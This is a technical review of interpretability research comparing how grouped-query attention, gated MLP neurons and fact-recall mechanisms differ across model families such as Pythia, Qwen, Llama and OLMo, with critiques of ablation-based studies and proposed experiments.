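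The query head is the natural unit for questions about attention patterns, since each query head has its own pattern. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), a study of heads that attend to the start of a text, defines its heads this way for three GQA models. The group is the better unit for asking whether information read from a token matters at all. The distinction also affects activation patching. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name-mover heads, and a researcher can still patch those queries one head at a time under GQA. Patching a key or a value would change every head in the group.

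### Pythia and Qwen2.5 at three sizes

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters), which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B), which use GQA. Venkatesh tested them on IOI, induction on random repeated tokens, and recall of facts (for example, completing "The capital of France is") from a set of 493 in ten subject areas. Venkatesh ablated heads and measured the drop in the logit difference or in the model's performance, then counted how many ablations it took to cause 80% of the possible drop.

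At the middle size, induction took 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a set of facts shared between the models, Pythia needed 50 ablations and Qwen needed one. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters, and that GQA makes large models easier to study.

The table shows the five heads with the largest effects on IOI in each model, written as layer and head, both counted from zero. The head counts for Qwen come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

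| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Five heads with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 8.9, 7.11, 3.3, 1.6, 11.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 12.8, 10.7, 0.2, 23.13, 15.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 16.30, 24.26, 27.30, 25.24, 23.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 23.0, 23.1, 23.2, 23.3, 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 |
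| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

Pythia's top heads are scattered across the network. In each Qwen model, the top five are neighbours in a single layer and belong to the same key-value group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, heads 6 to 11 form the second group.

Independent heads would be unlikely to line up like this in three models. We would expect this pattern if ablating any head in a group disabled the whole group, because all its members would then get the same score. Venkatesh describes this effect in an appendix, saying that ablating one key-value head ablates "an entire row of query heads simultaneously", but treats it as a sign of how GQA concentrates circuits rather than as a difference in what each ablation removes.

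The results on facts fit the same explanation. Counting from 0, the top heads are head 6 of 12 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 7 of 14 in the 0.5B model and head 0 of 28 in the 7B model. Each is the first head in its group, which a program would normally report if all the scores in the group were tied. If the scores were independent, the top head would be the first in its group in all three models about once in 300 tries.

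### Recounting the ablations

One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore probably removes half of a layer's attention, while one in Pythia-1.4B removes a sixteenth. Counting query heads instead of ablations affects the two results differently.

For induction, six ablations in Qwen could have removed between 6 and 36 of the model's 336 query heads (2% to 11%), depending on how many of the chosen heads shared a group. Ablations in Pythia removed 22 of 384 heads (6%). Qwen's induction circuit could therefore be more or less concentrated than Pythia's.

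For facts, removing one group of six query heads in Qwen did as much damage as removing 50 heads in Pythia. Counting the group as six heads instead of one lowers the ratio from 50 to about 8, which is still considerable. But this comparison isn't fair either, because the 50 Pythia heads were chosen one by one from across the network, while the six Qwen heads are neighbours. A better test would remove half a layer at a time in Pythia too, eight heads together, and count how many half-layers it takes to do the same damage.

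Venkatesh also reports that fact recall in Qwen changes suddenly between the smallest model and the larger ones, from a circuit spread over several heads to a single bottleneck. The paper gives two figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B, eight ablations in the text and one in a table. If the correct figure is one, the smallest model already has the bottleneck and there is no sudden change. Even if it is eight, three models are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from ordinary variation between training runs.

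### Damage in the first layer

In the two larger Qwen models, the group that matters most for IOI is in layer 0. This is an odd place for most of the circuit because no earlier head has moved any information, so a head in layer 0 can work only with individual tokens. It could act as a duplicate-token head, which just has to match two identical names, but it couldn't use the result to choose the other name.

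Every later layer also depends on the first layer's output. Zeroing a large share of the first layer's attention gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which could ruin IOI along with everything else the model does. Measuring how much the same ablation raises the loss on ordinary text would be an easy control. If the loss rises a great deal, the result is weak evidence about IOI in particular.

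General damage could also explain why Qwen's circuits look more stable, because a head whose ablation disables the model would rank first with any set of facts. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the top head for factual recall was in layer 12 with facts selected for that model and in layer 23 with the easier set shared between models. In Pythia-6.9B, it moved from layer 4 to layer 16. Venkatesh treats such changes as a weakness of MHA circuits, but Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for IOI in Pythia stays the same while individual heads change roles, so a change in the top head needn't mean that the mechanism is unstable.

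Pythia's parallel layers partly protect it from this kind of damage, and they are unrelated to GQA. In Qwen, the first MLP reads the output of the layer 0 heads, so silencing those heads also corrupts the MLP's input.

Zeroing is a crude method. The blog post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, which uses GQA. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and looked for the attention head driving a feature that responded to repetition. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised it by 7%. This is one feature in one model, and the author warns against relying on the sizes of the effects, but using only zeroing would have led to reporting a circuit that mean ablation doesn't support.

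### Differences between the two families

Even with a fair count, a comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 couldn't isolate the effect of GQA, because Qwen2.5 also has gated MLPs, RMSNorm, large bias terms in its queries and keys, a different tokenizer and different training data. Any of these might change how many heads a task depends on.

The tokenizer may change the task. The fact set contains prompts such as "World War II ended in", with "1945" as a single-token answer. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of the answer is "1" for any twentieth-century year. The shared set may leave out such facts, but they would make results on the full set hard to compare.

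The study's best evidence for concentration is Venkatesh's measurement of how strongly each query head shows the attention pattern of an induction head. Group ablation can't affect this measurement, and it scores each query head separately, since heads that share keys can still have different patterns. Qwen2.5-7B had noticeably fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the high-scoring heads clustered around layers 14 to 20. Part of the difference between the two larger models may be due to Pythia-6.9B having more heads in total (1,024 against 784), but the rest suggests that induction takes fewer heads in Qwen.

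Results from other models make it doubtful that GQA is the reason. Xu found that induction depends on far fewer heads in OLMo 1B than in Pythia 1B, although both probably use MHA, so the number can differ greatly without GQA. In Gemma-2-2B, which uses GQA, the leading induction heads in the survey by Adler and colleagues are in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of 26, so GQA evidently doesn't force induction heads into a narrow band of layers.

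*Through the Bottleneck* (2026), by contrast, finds all the induction heads in a single layer, layer 12, of a model with multi-head latent attention. This design, used in DeepSeek V3, compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector per token. The paper suggests that heads which need matching keys and values do better to draw on the same compressed vector than on different ones in different layers. This is a plausible reason for sharing to concentrate a circuit, but the paper offers it only as a hypothesis. The model also differs from MHA models in other ways, which raises the same comparison problem.

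GQA could also spread a circuit across more query heads, because a job may be easier to split between heads that share the same keys and values. The circuit would then occupy fewer groups but more query heads within each group, so whether GQA "concentrates" it would depend on whether a researcher counted groups or heads.

### Mislabelled models in the second study

Usama and Chang started from a broader question, whether models that represent a problem similarly also solve it similarly. They gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two models of about 70 billion to check some results at a larger scale. They compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' hidden states for the same problems, with the averages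 subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

A CKA of 1 means that both models arrange the problems in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between two models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

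They infer that findings about early processing, including those on induction heads and factual recall, should carry over between architectures, while findings about later reasoning probably won't. Their control weakens the inference about early processing. Pairs of untrained models, with random weights, had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. These averages may cover different layers from the 0.875, so they aren't strictly comparable with it. But untrained models can't have induction heads, so if they reach about the same similarity, a high CKA isn't evidence that two models share a mechanism.

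The claim about GQA comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. In six models, Usama and Chang zeroed the output of each attention head at three depths, one head at a time, and counted how many of the model's answers changed on 30 problems it had originally answered correctly. For each model, the table gives the largest effect of any one head, the label they gave the model, and the head counts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), which tabulates the designs of many open models, agrees with Alibaba's report on the two Qwen models.

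| Model | Label in the study | Query heads / key-value heads | Largest effect of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MHA | 12 / 2 | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | MHA | 32 / 32 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | MHA | Probably 8 / 1 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MHA | 16 / 2 | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GQA | 8 / 4 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GQA | 24 / 8 | 20.0% |

The study's labels split the models perfectly, with 43% to 63% for MHA and 20% for GQA, but it mislabels both Qwen models as MHA. They use GQA, with more query heads per key-value head than either of the models labelled GQA. Google's first 2B Gemma is usually described as having multi-query attention, the most extreme form of sharing, although this is less well confirmed than the Qwen figures. That leaves Hugging Face's SmolLM2 as the only certain case of MHA in the table.

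With the labels corrected, the largest effects in GQA models range from 20% to 63%, and the one clear MHA model falls near the middle of that range, so the contrast between GQA and MHA disappears. The figures are also rough, since 20% of 30 problems is six answers, and testing only three layers per model could easily miss its most important head. The same paper lists Qwen2.5-14B as having 40 layers, but the model has 48 layers and 40 query heads, so the paper's other architectural details are worth checking.

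Usama and Chang warn that findings from MHA models may not transfer to the GQA models now in use. They may be right, but this experiment doesn't show it. After the correction, the two May studies no longer contradict each other. Both found large effects from single ablations in Qwen models, so the cause may be something about Qwen.

### Six models that all share keys and values

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, because all six of their models use GQA. The models answered yes-or-no prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each was correct at least 98% of the time. The researchers took one head's output at the last token of a prompt whose answer was yes and patched it into the same prompt with the numbers swapped. The table shows the fraction of the gap between the two prompts' logits that the three most effective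 heads closed.

| Model | Query heads / key-value heads | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 / 2 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 / 8 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 / 8 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 8 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 / 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 9B both have two query heads for every key-value head, but the top head closes about a third of the gap in Qwen3-1.7B and less than a tenth in Gemma. GQA alone therefore doesn't produce concentrated circuits, at least on this task. Gemma is much larger, which may explain part of the difference, but Qwen2.5-7B is close to Gemma in size and its top head still has more than twice the effect of Gemma's.

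Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models do the comparison with one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many. Their figures support this for Gemma but not clearly for Llama, where the gap between the top two heads is larger than in Qwen2.5-7B. As further evidence about Llama, they report that the yes and no prompts form separate clusters in the residual stream at layer 13, two layers before its leading head. In the Qwen models, the clusters appear only after the leading heads have written to the stream. But they looked for clusters only along the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, so they could have missed an earlier signal in Qwen.

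The results for Qwen2.5-3B also show why it matters whether heads are studied individually or as a group. Its two leading heads, 5 and 7 in layer 24, share a key-value head with heads 0 to 4 and 6. Of those six, head 0 closes 7% of the gap, head 4 closes 3%, and the other four close less. Silencing the whole group would have made all eight heads appear responsible for an effect that depends mostly on two.

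### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would need models that differ only in their number of key-value heads to find out how GQA affects circuits. They could train three versions of a small model with 16 query heads per layer, giving them 16, 4 and 1 key-value heads per layer and using the same text in the same order. Each version would need several random seeds because circuits vary between runs of the same design. Sharing key-value heads also removes parameters, so one set of models should have slightly wider MLPs to compensate.

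The researchers would then replace the outputs of individual query heads with their averages and count how many heads account for 80% of the damage on IOI, induction and factual recall, while checking the loss on unrelated text. They would repeat the count with whole groups, and in the MHA version they would remove arbitrary sets of heads of the same size. If GQA concentrates circuits, the number of query heads needed to reach 80% should fall as the number of key-value heads falls, across most seeds. If only the number of groups falls, and arbitrary sets in the MHA version give the same result, the apparent concentration comes from counting groups instead of individual heads.

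Models of this kind exist, but no published study seems to have compared their circuits. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) reports on mixture-of-experts models with 32 query heads and different numbers of key-value heads. Each has 6.6 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 75 billion tokens. The study used these models to test a new form of attention and compared only their loss. Ainslie and colleagues compared T5's quality and speed before and after conversion, but didn't train a GQA version of T5 XXL from scratch.

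Their conversion method would allow a version of the experiment that takes less compute. Researchers could average the keys and values of Pythia-1.4B within groups of heads, then train the converted model and an unconverted copy on the same additional 15 billion tokens, 5% of the original training. Differences between the two would then come from sharing keys and values. Because the converted model would start with circuits that had formed under MHA, this would show whether GQA reorganises an existing circuit, but not whether training with GQA from the start would form a different one.

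## Gated MLPs and findings about single neurons

A GPT-2 neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. Researchers could describe it by listing the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. A neuron in a gated MLP responds to two directions and can either add its output direction to the stream or subtract it, so the usual ways of describing a neuron are incomplete.

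### One input direction or two

Let $x$ be the normalised residual stream at a token. Leaving out biases, which some gated models lack anyway, the two kinds of neuron write the following:

$$\text{GELU neuron:}\quad \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)\; w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

$$\text{SwiGLU neuron:}\quad \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x)\; w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The Swish function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, has nearly the same shape as GELU. Both are slightly negative for negative inputs, with minimums of −0.28 for Swish and −0.17 for GELU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which has GELU in place of Swish.

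Suppose the gate input, $w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$, is 2. Swish turns this into 1.76, and the neuron multiplies the result by the linear input, $w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x$, which can be positive or negative.

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation of the SwiGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | +0.81 |

The neuron adds its output direction in the first row and subtracts it by the same amount in the second. A GELU neuron with an input of −3 has an activation of about −0.004, so it is effectively off. The last two rows show that a gated neuron still produces some output when its gate is closed (when the gate input is negative).

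Developers adopted gated MLPs because they worked better. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU in 2020, had no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue from an analysis of two-layer networks that gating mainly speeds up training. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) points out that multiplying two inputs lets one neuron produce a curve, while a neuron with the simpler ReLU function can produce only a bent line. A single gated neuron can therefore compute more complex functions, so its behavior takes more work to explain.

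### Which texts turn a neuron on

Researchers usually interpret a GPT-2 neuron by running the model on a lot of text and reading the passages where the neuron is most active. For a gated neuron, the passages with the strongest positive and strongest negative activations both matter, and even together they may not show everything the neuron does.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, lists examples separately for each of the four combinations of signs that a neuron's gate and linear inputs can have. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. One neuron in its last layer has an output direction close to the word "again", while both of its input directions point away from "again". Its gate input was positive and its linear input negative 67.7% of the time, although, judging from the weights, the two should usually have the same sign. With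 these signs, the neuron suppresses "again", typically where the next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

When both inputs were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the neuron did the opposite and made "again" more likely where the word fits, for example after "once". These activations are weak because the gate is closed, so they wouldn't appear in a list of the strongest ones.

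Researchers also have to decide which number to call the activation. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the product of the gate's output and the linear input, whereas *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses the gate's output alone. The choice makes no difference when zeroing a neuron or scaling it up, because scaling the gate's output scales the product by the same factor. It matters for mean ablation, because fixing the product at its average makes the neuron's output constant, but if only the gate's output is fixed, the neuron's output still varies with the linear input. The choice can also affect which neurons a study selects. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neurons to detect factual errors, compared three measures built from these quantities. The measure that did best in Mistral and Qwen came a close second in Llama.

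### Keys, values and weights

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP works as a key-value memory. Each neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value that the neuron adds when the pattern appears. A gated neuron has two keys, and it may add or subtract its value depending on how the text matches the second key. ROME, the method for editing facts in GPT-2 XL, needs less adjustment for gated MLPs because its key is the activity of all the neurons in a layer together, and the matrix that turns this activity into the MLP's output works the same way in a gated MLP.

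Gated neurons are harder to interpret from their weights. In GPT-2, comparing a neuron's output weights with the unembedding matrix shows which words the neuron promotes when it is active. For a gated neuron, the same comparison shows which words it affects, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of its activation is only a convention.

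### Neurons that recur in copies of GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether neurons in one GPT-2 model have counterparts in another, which is useful to know before looking for counterparts in Llama. They compared replications of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations, averaged across the other models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

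Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) passed the 0.5 cutoff. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but was 4.2% in GPT-2 small, a difference that Gurnee and colleagues couldn't fully explain. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a strict cutoff will always leave few neurons. Still, if most neurons have no close match in a model that differs only in its random seed, there is no reason to expect one-to-one matches in a model with a different architecture.

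The universal neurons were easier to interpret than most. They are usually off and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. The most common kind, unigram neurons, respond to one word or part of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have neurons that respond to the letter itself and to words that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

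Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and become more common after the middle of the network. Suppression neurons lower the probability of a set of related tokens and outnumber prediction neurons in the last layers. A few neurons, called entropy neurons, hardly change the ranking of possible next tokens. They write a large vector in directions that barely affect the logits directly, but its size causes the final LayerNorm to scale down the rest of the residual stream, which makes the model less confident.

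### Six classes of gated neuron

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons in gated models by comparing their three weight vectors. It measures the cosine between each pair of vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Pairs with a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 count as related. In a model as wide as OLMo-7B, two random vectors would almost never reach 0.5. The table shows what each class does when the gate is open, and its share of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons.

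| Class | Output compared with linear input | Output related to gate? | Effect with the gate open | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Yes | Strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | No | Strengthens a direction if something else is also present | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Yes | Weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
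| Conditional depletion | Opposite | No | Weakens a direction if something else is also present | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Yes | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | No | Writes something different from what it reads | 54.6% |

They applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. In all of them, conditional enrichment is the most common way that neurons in the early-middle layers act on a direction they detect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and more than 80% of these do conditional enrichment. The proportion rises to about half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in later-middle layers. In the last few layers, fewer neurons act on their inputs,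 and those that do more often belong to the depletion or proportional-change classes.

In most neurons, the two input directions are nearly unrelated, but they can still help detect the same concept. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well", for example after "Oh", when both its gate and its linear input indicate that "well" is likely. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In two dimensions, a neuron with the single input direction $(1,0)$ responds to half of the plane. If it instead has a gate direction of $(1,0)$ and a linear input direction of $(0,1)$, it responds strongly and positively only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. A concept along $(1,1)$ still produces this response, but fewer unrelated inputs do.

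This classification uses only weights and covers every neuron, whereas the functional roles from GPT-2 apply to less than 1% of neurons in OLMo-7B. But the study includes no ablations. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add related concepts to a representation, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", but they leave testing this to later work. The neurons they describe in detail are from the last few layers, and they chose them because they were easy to interpret.

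### Opposite weights with a similar effect

Neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights sit mostly in the first quarter of GPT-2's layers, but mostly in the later layers of gated models. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the internal structure of gated models is quite different. However, in GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo-7B alike, the more a neuron's output weights oppose its input weights, the more often it tends to be on (or, in OLMo, to have its gate open).

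Despite the difference in weights, the function may be similar, because gated neurons still produce output when they are closed. Consider a neuron whose output weights point the same way as its linear input weights. With a gate input of 2, it adds 1.76 times what it reads. With a gate input of −1, it subtracts 0.27 times what it reads. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed in the middle layers of ten gated models. Together, the small subtractions from all the closed neurons shrink most of what the MLP reads. On average, the next gated MLP reduces a direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46% of its size, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of directions.

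GPT-2 and Pythia-160M also shrink what their MLPs read, but through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. A GELU neuron that is off can't do this because it changes very little when its input changes. The function therefore carries over to Llama, but the weights that produce it have opposite signs. Comparing only the weights would show enrichment in the middle layers of Llama and depletion in the early layers of GPT-2.

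Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the cause by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The fraction by which a layer shrank the previous layer's output fell from 0.336 to zero, and adjacent layers stopped writing in opposing directions. A control model with the same extra training changed little. Removing the negative part also raised the prediction loss from 2.72 to 2.89, so the model had relied on that part, though perhaps only because it was trained with it.

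This affects how researchers interpret a layer whose output opposes the previous layer's. Patrawala and colleagues suggested in 2025 that later layers selectively reject features that earlier layers propose. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next MLP shrank the previous layer's output at a different token by at least as much. Opposition between layers is therefore weak evidence that a gated model has rejected a specific feature.

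### Which GPT-2 families have a counterpart

Gerstner and Schütze searched OLMo-7B for the output roles that Gurnee and colleagues had defined, adapting the definitions to gated neurons.

| Family in GPT-2 | Counterpart in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|
| Prediction neurons | 1,319, mostly in the final layers |
| Suppression neurons | 410, mostly in the final layers |
| Partition neurons, which promote one set of tokens and suppress another | 1,000, a number fixed in advance by the choice of cutoff |
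| Entropy neurons | 2, both in the last layer |
| Attention-deactivation neurons, which make a head attend to the start of the text instead | 4, plus some already counted as partition neurons |
| Unigram neurons | Some likely cases, such as layer-4 neurons that respond to "Denmark" or "Vietnam" |
| Letter, previous-token, position and grammar neurons | Not tested |

The split between prediction and suppression is the least reliable part of the table. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from whether its two input directions point the same way, and they warn that this method isn't very trustworthy. It gives the wrong sign for the neuron that writes "again". It is safer to say that OLMo-7B has about 1,700 neurons that strongly affect a narrow set of tokens, and that many of these neurons may promote their tokens in some contexts and suppress them in others.

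Of the neuron families, position neurons most need retesting. In GPT-2, they are concentrated in the first three layers, where they can read the position vectors directly, but models with rotary encodings have no such vectors.

### Circuits made of neurons

Single neurons can still have large effects in gated models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B gets from a city such as Dallas to the capital of its state. The researchers found a cluster of neurons that seem to mean "say a capital". In most examples, varying the strength of the most important one was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They found this neuron by tracing how much each neuron contributed to the answer, without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

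In small models trained on arithmetic, gating has the opposite effect and makes single neurons matter less. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) measured how concentrated the MLP's work was in individual neurons. On one task, the score was 0.44 for an ungated MLP and 0.07 for a gated one. Halving the ungated MLP's width to match the gated one's neuron count gave a score of 0.45, so the difference in width wasn't the cause. On modular addition, with equal numbers of parameters, the ungated MLP scored 0.34 and the gated one 0.17.

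This is the best evidence that gating makes circuits harder to find, but it comes from very small models on artificial tasks. It is also compatible with the Llama result, since a model could spread most of its computation over many neurons and still have a few that can be used to change a particular answer.

Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss a neuron that matters. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six neurons that help a model deal with "an" before a vowel. The researchers removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers involved, except some that are always on, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. The distance was 4.56 with none of the six neurons kept, 0.68 with one of them, 0.07 with that one and a second, and 0.06 with all six. Removing the first neuron from the full group made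 hardly any difference, because the others could replace it. Gurnee and colleagues also found near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2, so this problem isn't specific to gating.

### Analysing an MLP from its weights

Gating could also make analysis easier, if developers left out the Swish function. A bilinear MLP simply multiplies the two inputs, and Pearce and colleagues showed in 2025 how to analyse one from its weights. Suppose neuron $k$ has gate weights $g_k$, linear input weights $u_k$ and output weights $d_k$. To find out what makes the layer write along some direction $r$, such as the direction for a particular word, we can combine all its neurons into one symmetric matrix:

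$$\sum_k (r\cdot d_k)(g_k\cdot x)(u_k\cdot x) = x^\top B_r\, x, \qquad B_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (r\cdot d_k)\,(g_k u_k^\top + u_k g_k^\top)$$

The eigenvectors $v_i$ of $B_r$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then rewrite the output as a sum of squares:

$$x^\top B_r\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is an input direction, and its eigenvalue gives the size and sign of its effect on $r$. For a single neuron that multiplies the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, the directions are $(1,1)$, which has a positive effect, and $(1,-1)$, which has a negative effect of the same size. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can use their eigenvectors to describe what the layer does for that word, without running any text through the model. GELU layers don't have an exact formula like this.

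Bilinear analysis doesn't apply directly to Llama or Qwen, which keep the Swish function, and researchers can't simply delete that function. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed only the negative part of the gate function from ten pretrained models without retraining, all ten stopped working properly. Their Qwen experiment suggests that a model can adapt to such a change with further training, but loses some quality. Bilinear analysis has therefore mostly yet to help researchers interpret the models people now use, and the extra sign combinations already complicate that work.

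### SAEs and transcoders

An SAE needs no new design for gated models because it only reconstructs activation vectors, however the model computed them. Gating affects a transcoder more, since a transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features. In the usual design, each feature reads one direction and can add its output direction but not subtract it, much like a GPT-2 neuron. Imitating one gated neuron therefore takes at least two features, one for when the neuron adds its output direction and one for when it subtracts it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite a 2026 study by Shabalin and Piotrowski with a similar finding, that many transcoder features were single gated neurons, split by the sign of their activation.

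A transcoder for a gated MLP also has to reproduce the general shrinking that closed gates cause. A large share of the neurons each contribute a little to this shrinking, so a few active features will capture it badly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan suggest that such methods could account for the shrinking before anyone interprets the features, but they didn't test this. One way would be to give the transcoder a separate linear path from input to output, leaving the sparse features to represent what the MLP does for particular inputs.

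## Where models recall facts: GPT-2, Llama and Qwen compared

In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing suggested that the model recalls a fact mainly in early and middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Many methods for editing facts rely on this result. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and concluded that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs. Later studies also find that early attention plays a role in Qwen, but they find that the MLPs matter most and that editing them works well.

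### Three tests of the same facts

Choe and colleagues present results for four models in the main text: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model R1. They used 100 statements that the models completed correctly, and took all measurements at the last token of the subject.

The first test, restoration, was Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and measures how much restoring the output of attention or of an MLP helps the model recover the correct answer. Early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama. In Qwen and its distillation, early attention also had large effects, mostly around the fourth layer.

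In the second test, severing, they restored a state again while holding attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the recovery was lost when they did this in the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Lost after severing attention | Lost after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
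| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test Qwen looks just like Llama. The model in which attention mattered most is GPT-2 XL, where the MLP account came from.

Choe and colleagues therefore ran a third test, knockout, and gave it the most weight. They zeroed the output of either attention or the MLPs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. Then they counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early MLPs lowered this count substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama. In Qwen and its distillation, blocking early attention also lowered it substantially. The paper plots the drops but doesn't state their sizes.

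For the Space Needle, the knockout score could count "tower" as well as "Seattle", so it doesn't measure whether the model gives the right answer. Blocking attention also changes what the MLPs receive, so a lower score could mean either that attention stores the facts or that the MLPs no longer had the information they needed to retrieve them.

### The other 13 models

The remaining models' results don't consistently follow model family. Restoring early attention had a significant effect in GPT-2 Large, as in Qwen. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring attention had no clear effect, but blocking early attention in the knockout test caused a clear drop. Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama-based R1 distillation behaved like GPT-2 XL.

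Choe and colleagues' appendix describes attention and MLPs as contributing jointly across the Qwen family, a weaker claim than the one in their abstract. Most Qwen models did lose a lot when they blocked early attention. The 14-billion-parameter distillation depended on both modules, and the 7-billion one gave inconsistent results. In every family, severing early MLPs did more damage than severing early attention.

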